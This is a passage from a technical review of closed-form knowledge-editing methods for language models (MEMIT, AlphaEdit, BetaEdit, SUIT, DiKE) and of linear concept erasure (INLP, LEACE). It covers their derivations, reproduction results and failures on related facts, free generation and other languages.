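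The two studies therefore agree more than their main claims suggest. The projector limits leakage per unit of update size, and the other terms in the objective must keep the updates small. In Liu and colleagues' study, leakage grew because the total update grew. Yang and colleagues could remove the projector without much harm because other terms still limited the update.

### Why protecting earlier edits helps everything else

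One of those other terms penalises disturbing earlier edits. Liu and colleagues call an update history-aware if it includes the keys of earlier edits, and history-agnostic if it doesn't. History-aware updates preserve earlier edits, as expected, but they also preserve general abilities, even though the added keys have nothing to do with general text. Liu and colleagues try to explain why.

They compare two versions of MEMIT that write one fact at a time. Their theorem states that the total update, summed over all steps, has a smaller norm in the history-aware version. The proof starts from the expansion

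‖Σₜ Dₜ‖² = Σₜ ‖Dₜ‖² + 2 Σ ⟨Dₛ, Dₜ⟩, with the last sum over all pairs s < t

where ⟨Dₛ, Dₜ⟩ multiplies matching entries of two updates and adds the products. If a new fact's key overlaps with earlier keys, a history-agnostic update partly repeats the earlier changes, and the cross terms accumulate. A history-aware update avoids the earlier directions, which makes the cross terms smaller.

The theorem assumes that the edits are non-conflicting, meaning no cross term is negative. This rules out edits that undo each other, such as setting the capital of France to Paris and then to London, because they could return the matrix to its original values.

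However, this assumption isn't sufficient. If all the keys are orthogonal, the two versions can make identical updates, so the inequality isn't always strict. It can even reverse. Suppose the first edit has key (1, 0), the second has the similar key (0.96, 0.28), and each must close a gap of length 1 in the same direction. Let the penalty for ordinary keys be a multiple of the identity matrix.

| Penalty for ordinary keys | Norm of total update, history-agnostic | Norm of total update, history-aware |
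|---|---|---|
| 1 × identity | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 × identity | 1.96 | 3.07 |

No cross term is negative in any of the four cases. With the strong penalty, the history-aware total is smaller, consistent with the theorem. With the weak penalty, the second edit has to change the value of (0.96, 0.28) while leaving that of (1, 0) almost unchanged. It can only use the small component by which the two keys differ, so it needs a large update. The more facts have been edited into a model, the more likely a new key is to resemble a combination of old ones. This may be why Yang and colleagues' updates exploded at λ = 10⁻⁵, since AlphaEdit's objective includes the same term for earlier edits.

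On Llama 3, with MEMIT's ordinary penalty, Liu and colleagues did find the pattern that their theorem describes. The history-aware total stayed smaller throughout 2,000 edits, and the difference widened. They also tried simpler ways to restrain the updates:

- doubling MEMIT's weight on ordinary text from 15,000 to 30,000
- replacing the keys of earlier edits with those of randomly chosen subjects
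- deleting the small entries of each update, as RECT does

Each reduced the total somewhat but also hurt editing performance, so the benefit comes at least partly from using the keys of the actual earlier edits.

Then they tested what happens when edits do conflict. They wrote each fact at the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of its subject. The last token of the prompt is often a word like "is", so many facts have almost the same key. After 300 history-aware edits to Llama 3, efficacy was 54.7%, compared with 96.8% at the subject token. After 2,000 edits it was zero, compared with 95.6%. CounterFact and ZsRE avoid this problem because each of their edits has a different subject, but anyone correcting several facts about one person will face it.

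### Restoring the penalty

BetaEdit puts back the term for ordinary text that AlphaEdit had dropped. For a projected update D, it minimises

‖DK₁ − R‖² + λ₁‖DK₀‖² + ‖DKₚ‖² + λ₂‖D‖²

It also extends the projector to cover the keys of earlier edits and recomputes it every 1,000 edits to save time. Liu and colleagues set λ₂ to 10, citing AlphaEdit, although Yang and colleagues give AlphaEdit's published value as 1. For a fair comparison, they also gave MEMIT the term for earlier edits. These are the efficacy scores on CounterFact.

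| | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, MEMIT | 97.0% | 85.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, BetaEdit | 98.0% | 90.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
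| GPT-J, BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

On Llama 3 and Qwen3, MEMIT without a projection still worked after 5,000 edits, by which point AlphaEdit had collapsed. Much of AlphaEdit's original advantage over MEMIT on Llama 3 may therefore have come from the term for earlier edits. AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT on GPT-J, so the projection can help on some models.

BetaEdit was the only one of the three methods that still worked on all the models after 10,000 edits. It kept Llama 3's MMLU score at 57.4, compared with 10.0 for a collapsed model. But even with BetaEdit, Llama 3's specificity on CounterFact fell from 21.8% to 10.2%, so more than half of the neighbouring facts it had known were no longer its top answer.

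Removing either change from BetaEdit reduced Llama 3's efficacy to zero by 5,000 edits. This is good evidence that the restored penalty matters. Liu and colleagues take it as proof that leakage matters, but the penalty reduces the size of the updates as well as the leakage, so the experiment doesn't show whether large updates or leakage caused the collapse.

*EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) had already moved earlier edits into the projector, which it updates after every step. It projects the latest keys with the current projector, finds the directions that remain, and removes those directions for all future edits. It also inverts a matrix with one row per new fact instead of one per dimension of key space, which contributes to a speed-up of up to 3.53 times.

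Lyu and colleagues prove that, without any cut-off, the projector protects every preserved key and every earlier edit exactly. But if K₀K₀ᵀ has full rank, this projector is zero from the start, so no edit is possible. Even with an empty K₀, each fact with an independent key would permanently use up one dimension, so Llama 3's edited layers could hold at most 14,336 such facts. The practical version therefore uses a cut-off. A second theorem bounds the resulting error in the projector by a sum over all the steps so far, capped at 1. The distance between two projectors never exceeds 1 anyway, so the bound gives no information once the sum reaches that value.

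### From 2,000 to 10,000 edits

At 2,000 edits, Suresh and Hariharan's rerun closely matched the published efficacy, generalisation and specificity on all three original models. When they continued past that point, the results became strange. Each table cell gives efficacy, then specificity, on CounterFact.

| | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.25% / 68.96% | 49.02% / 49.49% | 69.35% / 52.86% |
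| GPT-J | 99.80% / 75.70% | 48.28% / 51.41% | 97.83% / 62.18% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.50% / 66.05% | 49.22% / 51.31% | 48.48% / 51.84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.45% / 66.46% | 48.24% / 46.72% | 47.51% / 44.86% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models score at about chance level. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up. They leave open whether GPT-J's later recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

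A real recovery is hard to believe. Even if all of GPT-J's last 5,000 edits worked, an overall efficacy of 97.83% would require at least 95.7% of the first 5,000 to work too, and those had just scored 48.28%. AlphaEdit's term for earlier edits preserves whatever values the matrix currently returns, so it can't restore lost ones. Further edits wouldn't free up room in a full null space either.

Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that the 5,000-edit score for GPT-J comes from a fault in the run or the evaluation. In their tests, GPT-J kept 95.9% efficacy after 5,000 AlphaEdit edits, on a stricter test and with only one fact per batch. A real collapse is more plausible for Llama 3, because Liu and colleagues also found one by 5,000 edits. Its partial recovery doesn't raise the same problem, since it would score 69.35% if the first half of the edits stayed at chance and about 90% of the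 second half worked.

The results for Llama 3 8B are clearer on the tests of general ability. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about passages, and XSTest measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests while answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | 3,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 6,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
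|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| BoolQ | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| XSTest | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

MMLU hardly changed up to 3,000 edits, the range that Fang and colleagues had tested, but fell steeply after 5,000. A model that always gave the same answer on a balanced two-way test would score 0.33, if the F1 score is an average over both answers. The edited Llama 3 may therefore have stopped distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones.

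These scores also conflict with the editing scores. Between 5,000 and 10,000 edits, Llama 3's efficacy rose by 20 points while its MMLU score fell from 0.52 to 0.11. Either the two sets of tests come from different runs, or an almost useless model can still give the new object a higher probability than the old one in most prompts. The second explanation is possible, since Llama 3.2 3B had an efficacy of 97.45% after 2,000 edits even though its MMLU score had dropped from 0.54 to 0.09.

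### Incoherent text behind normal scores

Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the two scores that depend on generated text. Fluency measures how little the text repeats itself, and consistency measures how closely it resembles reference texts about the new object. For Llama 3 after 2,000 edits, Fang and colleagues report a consistency of 32.40 and a fluency of 622, while Suresh and Hariharan got 3.44 and 569. They read the output and found it incoherent.

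The unedited model had the same problem, with a consistency of 3.55 instead of the published 24.14, so editing can't be the whole explanation. They traced part of it to a function in the published code that generates text for several prompts at once. It sets up the computation at the length of the shortest prompt, which may misalign the stored attention data for the longer ones. When they replaced it with a standard library function and ran one prompt at a time, the unedited model's scores moved closer to the published ones, but the edited models still produced incoherent text with low consistency.

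Suresh and Hariharan report this as unresolved. There may be another bug, or AlphaEdit may damage text generation in a way that the main scores don't detect. The second explanation is possible because those scores only compare the probabilities of two objects and don't evaluate the text the model generates.

Two observations suggest a bug. Llama 3 kept its MMLU and BoolQ scores after 2,000 edits, which would be surprising if it could no longer write. Yang and colleagues also print sample outputs from models with about 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, and these are readable even when wrong. For example, after an edit changed a woman's occupation to music professor, the model gave it as "music teacher and calligrapher". But Yang and colleagues used instruction-tuned models and chat-formatted prompts, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

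### The failure on Gemma 2

AlphaEdit carried over well to some newer models. On Qwen2.5 3B it reached 99.80% efficacy after 2,000 edits, and specificity fell only from 84.01% to 79.97%. It failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about editing, because the unedited model already had an efficacy of 46.35%. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the unedited model gave Berlin a slightly higher probability than Paris.

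The Gemma 2 results are more informative. Its tokeniser adds a start marker to every string, so the evaluation at first used the wrong token. After Suresh and Hariharan corrected this, the unedited model behaved normally, assigning a probability of 20% to Paris and 0.01% to Berlin. Editing still failed: efficacy was 45.25% on CounterFact, and on ZsRE it fell from 10.85% before editing to 0.43%.

They suspect a difference in architecture. In the other models, the value Wk goes straight into the hidden state, which becomes h + Wk. Gemma 2 normalises the value first:

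h + RMSNorm(Wk)

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Suresh and Hariharan argue that this extra step may invalidate both the search for new values and the null-space guarantee.

An exact guarantee would still hold after this normalisation, as it would after any later layer, because an unchanged input gives an unchanged output. The approximate guarantee is more vulnerable because RMSNorm divides its input by the input's size, which magnifies any leakage where a block's output is small.

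The new values are more likely to be the problem. AlphaEdit, like MEMIT, searches for a target hidden state by running the real network, so the target reflects Gemma 2's normalisation. But it then uses the difference between the target and the current hidden state as the change needed in the value, which is correct only if values add directly to the hidden state.

Suppose the current value is (3, 4) and the hidden state needs to change by (2, 0). AlphaEdit's target would be (5, 4). With learned factors of 1, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13) and (5, 4) into (1.10, 0.88). The hidden state therefore changes by (0.26, −0.25), which is far too small and points in a different direction. A larger value wouldn't help much, because normalisation fixes the length of the block's contribution. The remaining gap would pass to the next edited layer, which would make an even larger update and run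 into the same limit.

This would explain why new facts don't take hold and, through the oversized updates, why the model also loses existing knowledge. But Suresh and Hariharan offer it only as a possible cause. They note that Gemma 2's low scores before editing could mean it is more fragile, and they had to choose its layers and settings themselves. They also didn't measure how much of the intended change reached the hidden state, which would test the explanation directly.

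There is also some evidence against this explanation. Olmo 3 appears to normalise the output of its feed-forward blocks in the same way, and Yang and colleagues edited it with AlphaEdit at 99.48% efficacy and 72.76% specificity. If the two architectures do match, normalisation alone can't account for the failure.

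## Tests on related facts, free text and other languages

Most of the scores so far come from the edited sentence, rewordings of it and prompts about neighbouring subjects. Users of an edited model will also ask about what follows from the new fact and about the subject's other properties, and they will want answers in whole sentences, sometimes in another language. Closed-form edits do much worse on tests of these uses. The cause can be the key and value that the editor chose, the linear algebra that wrote them into the matrix, or the later layers. Some tests separate these causes better than others.

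### Editing a model of a known graph

It is often unclear what an edit should change. If an edit makes Reggie Miller the most valuable player of the 1998 NBA season instead of Michael Jordan, should the model also place Miller on the Chicago Bulls? Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) raise this question in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* and avoid it by training a small transformer from scratch on an invented world whose facts are all known.

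The world has 2,048 numbered entities, arranged in a ring in three different random orders. In each order, an entity has eight relations, one to each of its four nearest neighbours on each side, so there are 24 relations in total. The relations constrain each other, so if 12 is the next entity clockwise from 7, then 7 must be the next one anticlockwise from 12. The training texts are random walks through this graph that alternate between entities and relations, and some steps combine two relations. The training data omits one fact from some inverse pairs.

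On the first ring order, the trained model recalled 98.3% of the training facts, inferred 98.2% of the missing inverse facts and correctly answered 88.2% of unseen combinations of two relations. Its internal vectors had the same structure as the data. When Nishi and colleagues held the relation fixed and reduced the second layer's attention outputs for all entities to three dimensions, the points formed a ring in the correct order.

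They then applied ROME to the first of the model's two layers, and repeated the experiment with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, a related closed-form method. Corrective edits fixed facts the model had learned wrongly. Counterfactual edits replaced a correct answer with an entity one to four places away from it in the ring. The table shows the average change in direct recall, in percentage points, on a ring order that the edit neither changed nor used.

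| | Corrective edit | 1 place away | 2 places | 3 places | 4 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −21.8 | −1.8 | −67.0 | −76.1 | −77.9 |
| MEMIT | −6.5 | −1.2 | −51.9 | −64.0 | −70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.8 | −0.9 | −47.5 | −59.6 | −66.1 |
| PMET | −2.0 | −1.0 | −43.4 | −44.3 | −52.7 |

Editing in a single false fact could thus destroy most of the model's knowledge of an unrelated order, and even correcting a mistake made the model worse overall.

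To measure what happened to the ring, Nishi and colleagues computed the distance between the vectors of every pair of entities. With S₀ as the matrix of distances before the edit and S as the matrix after it, the distortion is

R = ‖S − S₀‖ / ‖S₀‖

R is zero only if every distance stays the same, so it is positive when two entities swap places, even though the overall shape is intact. Across corrective edits, R explained 90.5% of the variance in lost accuracy, and the ring visibly broke up in the most damaged models. With ROME, average R on the uninvolved order rose from 1.8 for edits of one place to 21.9 for two places and 28.7 for four. Nishi and colleagues call this "representation shattering" and propose it as the reason edits harm general abilities.

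R is an imperfect measure of shape because it also rises when all distances grow by the same factor, a change that keeps the ring intact and that a later normalisation can undo. If the reported values are plain ratios and not percentages, an R of 21.9 means the distances grew about twentyfold overall, so much of the distortion would be a change of scale. R is also hard to compare between methods. For edits of two places, MEMIT's R was 7.5, about a third of ROME's, although MEMIT did more than three quarters as much damage to recall. For both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, R fell slightly between three places and four while accuracy kept falling.

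Nishi and colleagues argue that choosing a more distant answer is close to intervening on the geometry itself, which would make the link causal. They don't claim to have proved this, and a more distant answer also needs a different value, which could harm accuracy in other ways.

Under ROME's leakage formula, an edit changes the value of another key by r times the overlap between the two keys, where r is the gap the edit has to close. Only r depends on the new answer, so for a given subject the overlaps are the same whether that answer is one place away or four. The extra damage from more distant answers must therefore come from the new value. The search for that value stops once the model's top answer changes. Moving to an adjacent entity with a similar representation probably takes only a small step, which would explain why those edits did so little harm.

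The overlap between keys determines how much of r reaches other entities. Some of r must have reached them, because the later layers would have returned the old answers for any prompt whose values had not changed. But the distortion was measured after the second layer's attention, so these results don't show whether the leakage was large from the start or the later layer amplified it.

The small model probably exaggerates the problem. Its hidden states have only 24 entries, so with the usual fourfold widening its keys would have 96, compared with 14,336 in Llama 3 8B. All 2,048 entities would have to share that 96-dimensional space.

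Nishi and colleagues therefore looked for the same effect in pretrained models. Llama 3 8B arranges the months in a ring, visible from layer 19. They used MEMIT to write 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another, with each answer one, two or three months too early. The ring became more distorted as the error grew, and the model's score on a reasoning benchmark gradually declined. Mamba's ring broke up in the same way. However, each month was the subject of three edits with different answers, and the key at "January" is the same in all three prompts because the number of months comes after it. Conflicts between these edits may account for some of the damage.

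They also used ROME to move 25 European cities to other countries in GPT-2 XL. Moving a city to the country farthest away in the model's representation space distorted the representations 15% more, on average, than moving it to the closest one. The effect was in the same direction as in the synthetic model, but far weaker.

### Reversed statements and multi-step questions

An edit can also fail by changing too little. Suppose we edit a model so that it completes "The capital of France is" with "Lyon". It may still complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France", because the word "France" does not occur in that prompt and so its key never enters the edited matrix.

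In the 2×2 example from the first section, let (1, 0) be the key at "France" and (0, 1) the key at "Paris". The plain update leaves the value for (0, 1) unchanged, so the later unit doesn't change either. If none of the prompt's other keys overlap with the key for "France", the model must give the same answer as before the edit.

This failure comes from the choice of key. The update was computed correctly, and storing a different value at "France" would not have helped. Better protection of other keys makes the failure more certain. If AlphaEdit preserved every key in "Paris is the capital of" exactly, its theorem would guarantee the outdated answer, because it covers all facts stored under the preserved keys, including those the edit has made false. Meng and colleagues already noted in the ROME paper that a fact and its reversal need separate edits.

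Multi-step questions fail differently. The prompt "The river that flows through the capital of France is the" contains the edited subject, so the new value enters the computation. But the value search only rewarded the model for saying "Lyon" after a direct prompt. To answer "Rhône", the later layers have to look up the river that flows through Lyon. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the value lacked the information needed for this step or the later layers failed to use it.

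MQuAKE is a set of such multi-step questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use it alongside the standard tests for their editor, DiKE, in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*. RippleEdits covers a wider range of consequences by checking whether an edit carries over to facts linked to it by several kinds of logical relation. The method in *SUIT* matches or outperforms earlier editors on RippleEdits. An edit can fail on reversed statements and multi-step questions for different reasons, so the answers to either kind of test aren't enough to locate the failure.

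### Several facts about one subject

All facts about a subject share the key at the subject's last token. An editor that changes the model's answer for the president of the United States must therefore preserve its answer for the capital, even though both depend on the value being edited.

Zhang and colleagues built the FINE-KED test set to measure this. For each edit, it includes questions about another property of the same subject, with three difficulty levels based on how closely the two properties are related. The table gives efficacy and average accuracy on other properties.

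| | Efficacy, Llama 3 8B | Other properties, Llama 3 8B | Other properties, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 23.9% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| ROME | 99.8% | 53.0% | 50.3% |
| MEMIT | 98.7% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.2% | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| DiKE | 99.1% | 70.6% | 71.3% |

AlphaEdit's projection can't solve this problem because it acts on keys. If a prompt begins with the subject, the subject's key is the same whichever property follows, so the failure lies in the value, which has changed in ways that affect other properties. This is less clear for FINE-KED's prompts. In "The name of the capital city of the USA is", the property comes before the subject, so the keys can differ somewhat between properties.

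DiKE restricts the value instead of the key. Zhang and colleagues first train a small network to split a subject's hidden state into a part related to the edited fact and a part that is not. Let W₃ be the matrix with which this network reads the unrelated part. DiKE adds a penalty on the change that W₃ can detect, and the least-squares solution becomes

D = (I + W₃ᵀW₃)⁻¹ D_MEMIT

The new factor multiplies on the left, so it acts on the matrix's output. If W₃ amplifies a direction by a factor s, the formula divides MEMIT's change in that direction by 1 + s². The update is still closed-form, but it depends on a trained network that may not separate the properties correctly. Llama 3 still lost about ten points on other properties after editing with DiKE.

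Writing some of the subject's other facts into the model together with the edit also raised accuracy on other properties in Llama 3, from 53.0% to 62.3% for ROME and from 61.5% to 66.3% for MEMIT. A closed-form edit can therefore prevent part of the damage if the editor lists the facts to protect.

*SUIT* provides cleaner evidence because it keeps AlphaEdit's formula and changes only the key and value that go into it. It collects the keys of 10,000 subjects, finds the directions they share most strongly and removes these from the key of each new edit. It restricts the change in the value to two directions, one meant to promote the new answer and one meant to suppress the old one. The results below come from 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and cover only CounterFact facts that the model answered correctly before editing, so specificity starts at 100%.

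| | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 88.7% | 31.0% |
| With new keys only | 96.4% | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| With new values only | 99.7% | 83.8% | 44.6% |
| With both (SUIT) | 99.7% | 90.3% | 74.2% |

Changing only the key, with the same formula and the same later layers, more than doubled specificity, so most of AlphaEdit's damage to neighbouring subjects in this test came from its choice of key. Direct measurements in the same paper support this. At the first edited layer, the squared change to neighbours along the shared directions was 81% as large as the squared total change for AlphaEdit, compared with 2% for SUIT. With the new keys alone, edits carried over to fewer rewordings, but adding the new values more than made up for this.

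### Letting the model write its own answer

An edited model can get even the edited fact wrong when it has to write out the answer unaided. Many tests miss this because they supply the correct earlier tokens before the model predicts each next one. A model that predicts each token correctly 95% of the time under these conditions scores 95%, but it writes a four-token answer without error only 81% of the time.

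In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues scored the same single edits to Llama 2 7B Chat with the correct answer fed in and with free generation. Each cell gives the two scores in that order. QAEdit is a third set of questions, and MEND is an editor that uses a trained network to turn gradients into weight changes.

| | ZsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.4% / 74.1% | 99.6% / 83.6% | 95.5% / 58.5% |
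| MEMIT | 95.0% / 68.5% | 99.7% / 79.7% | 92.9% / 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% / 56.2% | 100.0% / 86.7% | 100.0% / 61.1% |
| MEND | 96.7% / 28.8% | 99.7% / 47.8% | 94.2% / 33.3% |

Fine-tuning and MEND show the same kind of drop without the closed-form formulas, so the linear algebra is unlikely to be the main cause. For ROME and MEMIT, a more likely cause is the value search, whose loss rewards the tokens of the new answer but not stopping afterwards or staying consistent with it. Another possible cause is that the model produces a new key with every token it writes, and the later layers combine the results. The scores can't separate these explanations. They were measured after one edit to a fresh model, so the drop doesn't come from the damage caused by long editing sequences, such as the incoherent text seen after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits.

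On reworded CounterFact prompts, the two closed-form methods scored only slightly lower when the model generated its answer freely than when the answer was fed in. ROME fell from 45.2% to 42.0%, and MEMIT from 51.3% to 46.0%. Most of their failures occurred because the edit had not carried over to the reworded prompt, not because the model was generating freely.

### From English to other languages

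Translating a prompt tests an edit more severely than rewording it in the same language. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited CounterFact facts in English and tested them in four other languages. With AlphaEdit on Llama 3.1 8B, efficacy was 97.0% in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. Results for the other editors are harder to compare across languages because they worked poorly even in English, where ROME reached 50.8% and MEMIT 5.2%.

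Their geometric explanation starts from ROME's leakage formula. Let k₁ be the subject's key in English and r₁ the change in value that the English edit writes. Let k₂ be the key in the other language and r₂ the change that an edit made in that language would write. The English edit moves the value of k₂ by αr₁, where

α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

For an unrelated subject this number measures unwanted leakage, but here a large α is desirable. To compare r₂ with αr₁, split r₂ into γr₁, the part along r₁, and a remainder r₂⊥ at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

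‖r₂ − αr₁‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r₂⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

The first term depends on how well the keys match. The second depends only on the two values, so improving the keys can't reduce it. In Llama 3.1, α was 0.21 for German and below 0.1 for the other languages, but the remainder was about 0.9 times as long as r₁ in every case, so it made up over 90% of the squared gap. AlphaEdit can't reduce this part either, because its projection acts on keys. Choosing the best of seven layers for each fact still left the remainder at 0.77 to 0.80.

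Verma and colleagues conclude that the value is the main bottleneck, but their control experiment suggests some caution. For 21 facts that can be stated in either direction, the remainder was 0.72 for an English paraphrase, 0.83 for both a reversed English statement and the German translation, and between 0.92 and 1.03 for the other languages. So even in English, two searches for the same fact lead to quite different values. Several different values may produce the same answer, so a large remainder doesn't prove that the English value would fail in German.

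The gap is also only weakly linked to the model's behaviour. Verma and colleagues compared the size of the gap with how much better an edit made directly in the target language would have worked, and found a rank correlation between 0.11 and 0.22. Their bound shows that, to a first approximation, a small gap implies a small loss, but the loss need not be large when the gap is.

They also tried to improve the keys by training the model to use similar internal vectors for translations of the same fact. The table compares ROME edits before and after this training. The relative gap is the square root of the expression above, calculated from their averages.

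| Tested in | α | Relative gap | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 → 0.86 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 72.6% → 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.03 → 0.62 | 0.92 → 1.02 | 49.6% → 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.02 → 0.52 | 0.90 → 0.99 | 46.7% → 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.58 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 33.6% → 39.5% |

The keys matched far better after training, but efficacy rose clearly only in Urdu and Chinese, which supports the claim that matching keys are not enough. The gap doesn't predict the results either, since it grew in Urdu, where efficacy improved most, and shrank slightly in German, where efficacy fell. The training also changed the model, lowering its accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test by 4 to 8 points, so the later layers may have responded differently to the same edit. The linear algebra wrote the English fact as intended in each case, but the experiment can't separate the effect of an unsuitable value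 from that of the later layers.

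## LEACE: removing a concept from every linear predictor

The edits so far change what a model returns for particular subjects. Linear concept erasure instead removes information, such as an author's gender or a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this with a formula. After the change, provably no linear predictor can recover the concept from the vectors used to fit LEACE, and provably no other affine map (a linear map plus a constant) achieves this with a smaller average change. An editor can often build the map into a weight matrix.

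### Erasing with trained probes

Before LEACE, a common method was to train a probe and delete the directions it used. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) called this iterative null-space projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. They trained a linear probe to predict the concept, then projected all the vectors onto the probe's null space so that the probe could no longer predict it. Other directions usually still carried part of the concept, so they trained a new probe on the projected vectors and repeated this until no probe beat guessing the most common class.

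A linear probe on word vectors could at first tell male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Deleting ten hand-picked directions instead, such as the difference between "he" and "she", only lowered it to 80.7%.

But INLP can need many rounds. To remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 probes, each of which deleted one of 768 dimensions. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) attributes the slow progress to the probes, which were support vector machines. These place their boundary according to the examples closest to it. The other examples have little influence on the deleted direction, so the two classes can still differ overall after a projection.

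### Collateral damage

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) reports the more serious problem that a probe can pick up features unrelated to the concept, even when the concept's own features would give it perfect accuracy.

Suppose a representation consists of a task feature t and a concept feature c. Texts at (t, c) = (1, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 3) have the concept, and their mirror images at (−1, −1), (−1, −3) and (1, −3) do not. The sign of c separates the two classes, with the nearest texts at distance 1 from the boundary. The sign of t + c also separates them, with the nearest texts at distance 1.41. A probe that maximises this distance will therefore use t as well as c. Deleting the probe's direction moves the text at (1, 3) to (−1, 1), which reverses the sign of its task feature. A classifier that uses only t now gets this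 text wrong because of the text's concept feature.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that could not have learned to use the concept, because it had the same value in all their training texts. One classifier detected number words, and the concept to remove was sentence length. INLP should not have affected this classifier, but its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, however weakly the two labels were correlated. It fell sooner when the correlation was stronger. The same happened to a classifier that detected contradictions between sentences, with negation words as the concept, except when the labels were uncorrelated.

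Stopping early did not solve the problem. In one run, where the labels agreed for 80% of texts, accuracy started to drop after about seven rounds. By then, changing the concept in the input shifted the classifier's output probability by about 25%, so the partly cleaned classifier relied on sentence length more than the original had.

These results also undermine amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses a concept by removing the concept with INLP and treating a drop in performance as evidence of use. In these experiments, performance dropped even though the classifiers had never used the concept.

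### A condition on class means

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) removes a concept without using probes. It proves that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when all its classes have the same mean representation.

Let X be the representation of a random text, pⱼ the share of texts in class j, and μⱼ the mean of X in that class. A linear predictor outputs AX + b, and a loss ℓ scores this output against the true class. The loss must be convex in the output, as it is in logistic regression and least squares. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so

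average loss = Σⱼ pⱼ · E[ℓ(AX + b, j) | class j] ≥ Σⱼ pⱼ · ℓ(Aμⱼ + b, j)

If every μⱼ equals the overall mean μ, the right-hand side is the loss of the constant prediction Aμ + b, so no linear predictor can have a lower loss than the best constant prediction.

For the converse, let Zⱼ be 1 for texts in class j and 0 for all others. Its covariance with the representation is

Cov(X, Zⱼ) = pⱼ(μⱼ − μ)

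If some class mean differs from μ, this covariance isn't zero, and a linear regression of Zⱼ on X has a smaller squared error than any constant prediction. Linear guardedness, equal class means and zero covariance are therefore equivalent.

Now put the covariances for all the classes side by side in a matrix Σ_XZ. An affine map r(x) = Px + b turns this matrix into PΣ_XZ, so the map erases the concept exactly when

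PΣ_XZ = 0

P has to delete every direction in which a class mean differs from the overall mean. The columns of Σ_XZ sum to zero, so k classes have at most k − 1 such directions. For a concept with two classes, like gender in the biographies, P has to delete only one direction.

### The smallest change

Many matrices satisfy this condition, including P = 0, which destroys everything. LEACE picks the map that minimises the average of ‖r(X) − X‖². The best constant is b = μ − Pμ, which keeps the overall mean in place. Write D = P − I and let Σ be the covariance matrix of X. The problem is then to minimise tr(DΣDᵀ) subject to DΣ_XZ = −Σ_XZ. ROME minimises the same expression under the same kind of constraint, so the derivation given for ROME also works here. For two classes whose means differ by d, the result is

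r(x) = x − d · dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

Belrose and colleagues write the general formula with a whitening matrix S = Σ^(−1/2):

r(x) = x − S⁻¹ΠS(x − μ)

Multiplying by S whitens the representation, so that it varies equally in all directions. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of SΣ_XZ, which contains the directions in which the whitened class means differ. The formula subtracts the component in those directions and undoes the whitening. If Σ has no inverse, pseudoinverses replace the inverses.

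A projection that is perpendicular after whitening is usually slanted, or oblique, in the original space. A perpendicular projection takes each vector to the nearest point of a given subspace, but in LEACE the subspace isn't given in advance. The condition PΣ_XZ = 0 fixes only which directions P deletes, and LEACE chooses the subspace the vectors end up in.

In this example, four equally common texts have the representations below. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so P must remove the direction of the first coordinate.

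| Class | Original | INLP, one round | Perpendicular projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| A | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
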